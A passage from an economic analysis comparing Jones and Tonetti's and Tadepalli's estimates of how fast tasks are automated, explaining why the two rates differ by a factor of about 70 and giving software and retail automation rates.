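| 116% (AI research tasks, Tadepalli) | 116% | 166% | 298% |

Going from strict weak links to Tadepalli's σ of 0.61 makes the limit grow about two and a half times as fast, while going from the slowest automation rate to the fastest makes it grow nearly 70 times as fast.

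That factor of 70 is not a disagreement about one quantity, though, because the two rates measure different things:

- **The tasks.** Jones and Tonetti cover the whole of private business, including work that needs hands. Tadepalli covers AI research, most of it software work, where AI has improved fastest.
- **What counts as automated.** For Jones and Tonetti, machines must actually be doing the task across the industry, which requires firms to buy them and reorganise. Tadepalli counts a task once AI can do it half the time in a test.
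- **How the tasks add up.** Jones and Tonetti give every task on their list equal weight. Tadepalli weights tasks by working time.
- **The period.** One rate is an average over 73 years. The other comes from a few years of very rapid progress and may not last.

Software offers a closer comparison. Jones and Tonetti find that machines took over tasks in the software industry at 3.2% a year between 1987 and 2017, and that the rate rose substantially during that period. Someone could repeat their estimate for the years since 2023, counting only tasks that companies no longer give to people. The rate would probably be well above 3.2% and well below 116%, because companies still pay people to check work that AI can do. Even a very high rate would be weak evidence about the whole economy, because software is only 2% of it. In retail trade, machines have taken over only about half of the tasks,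 at 1.6% a year.
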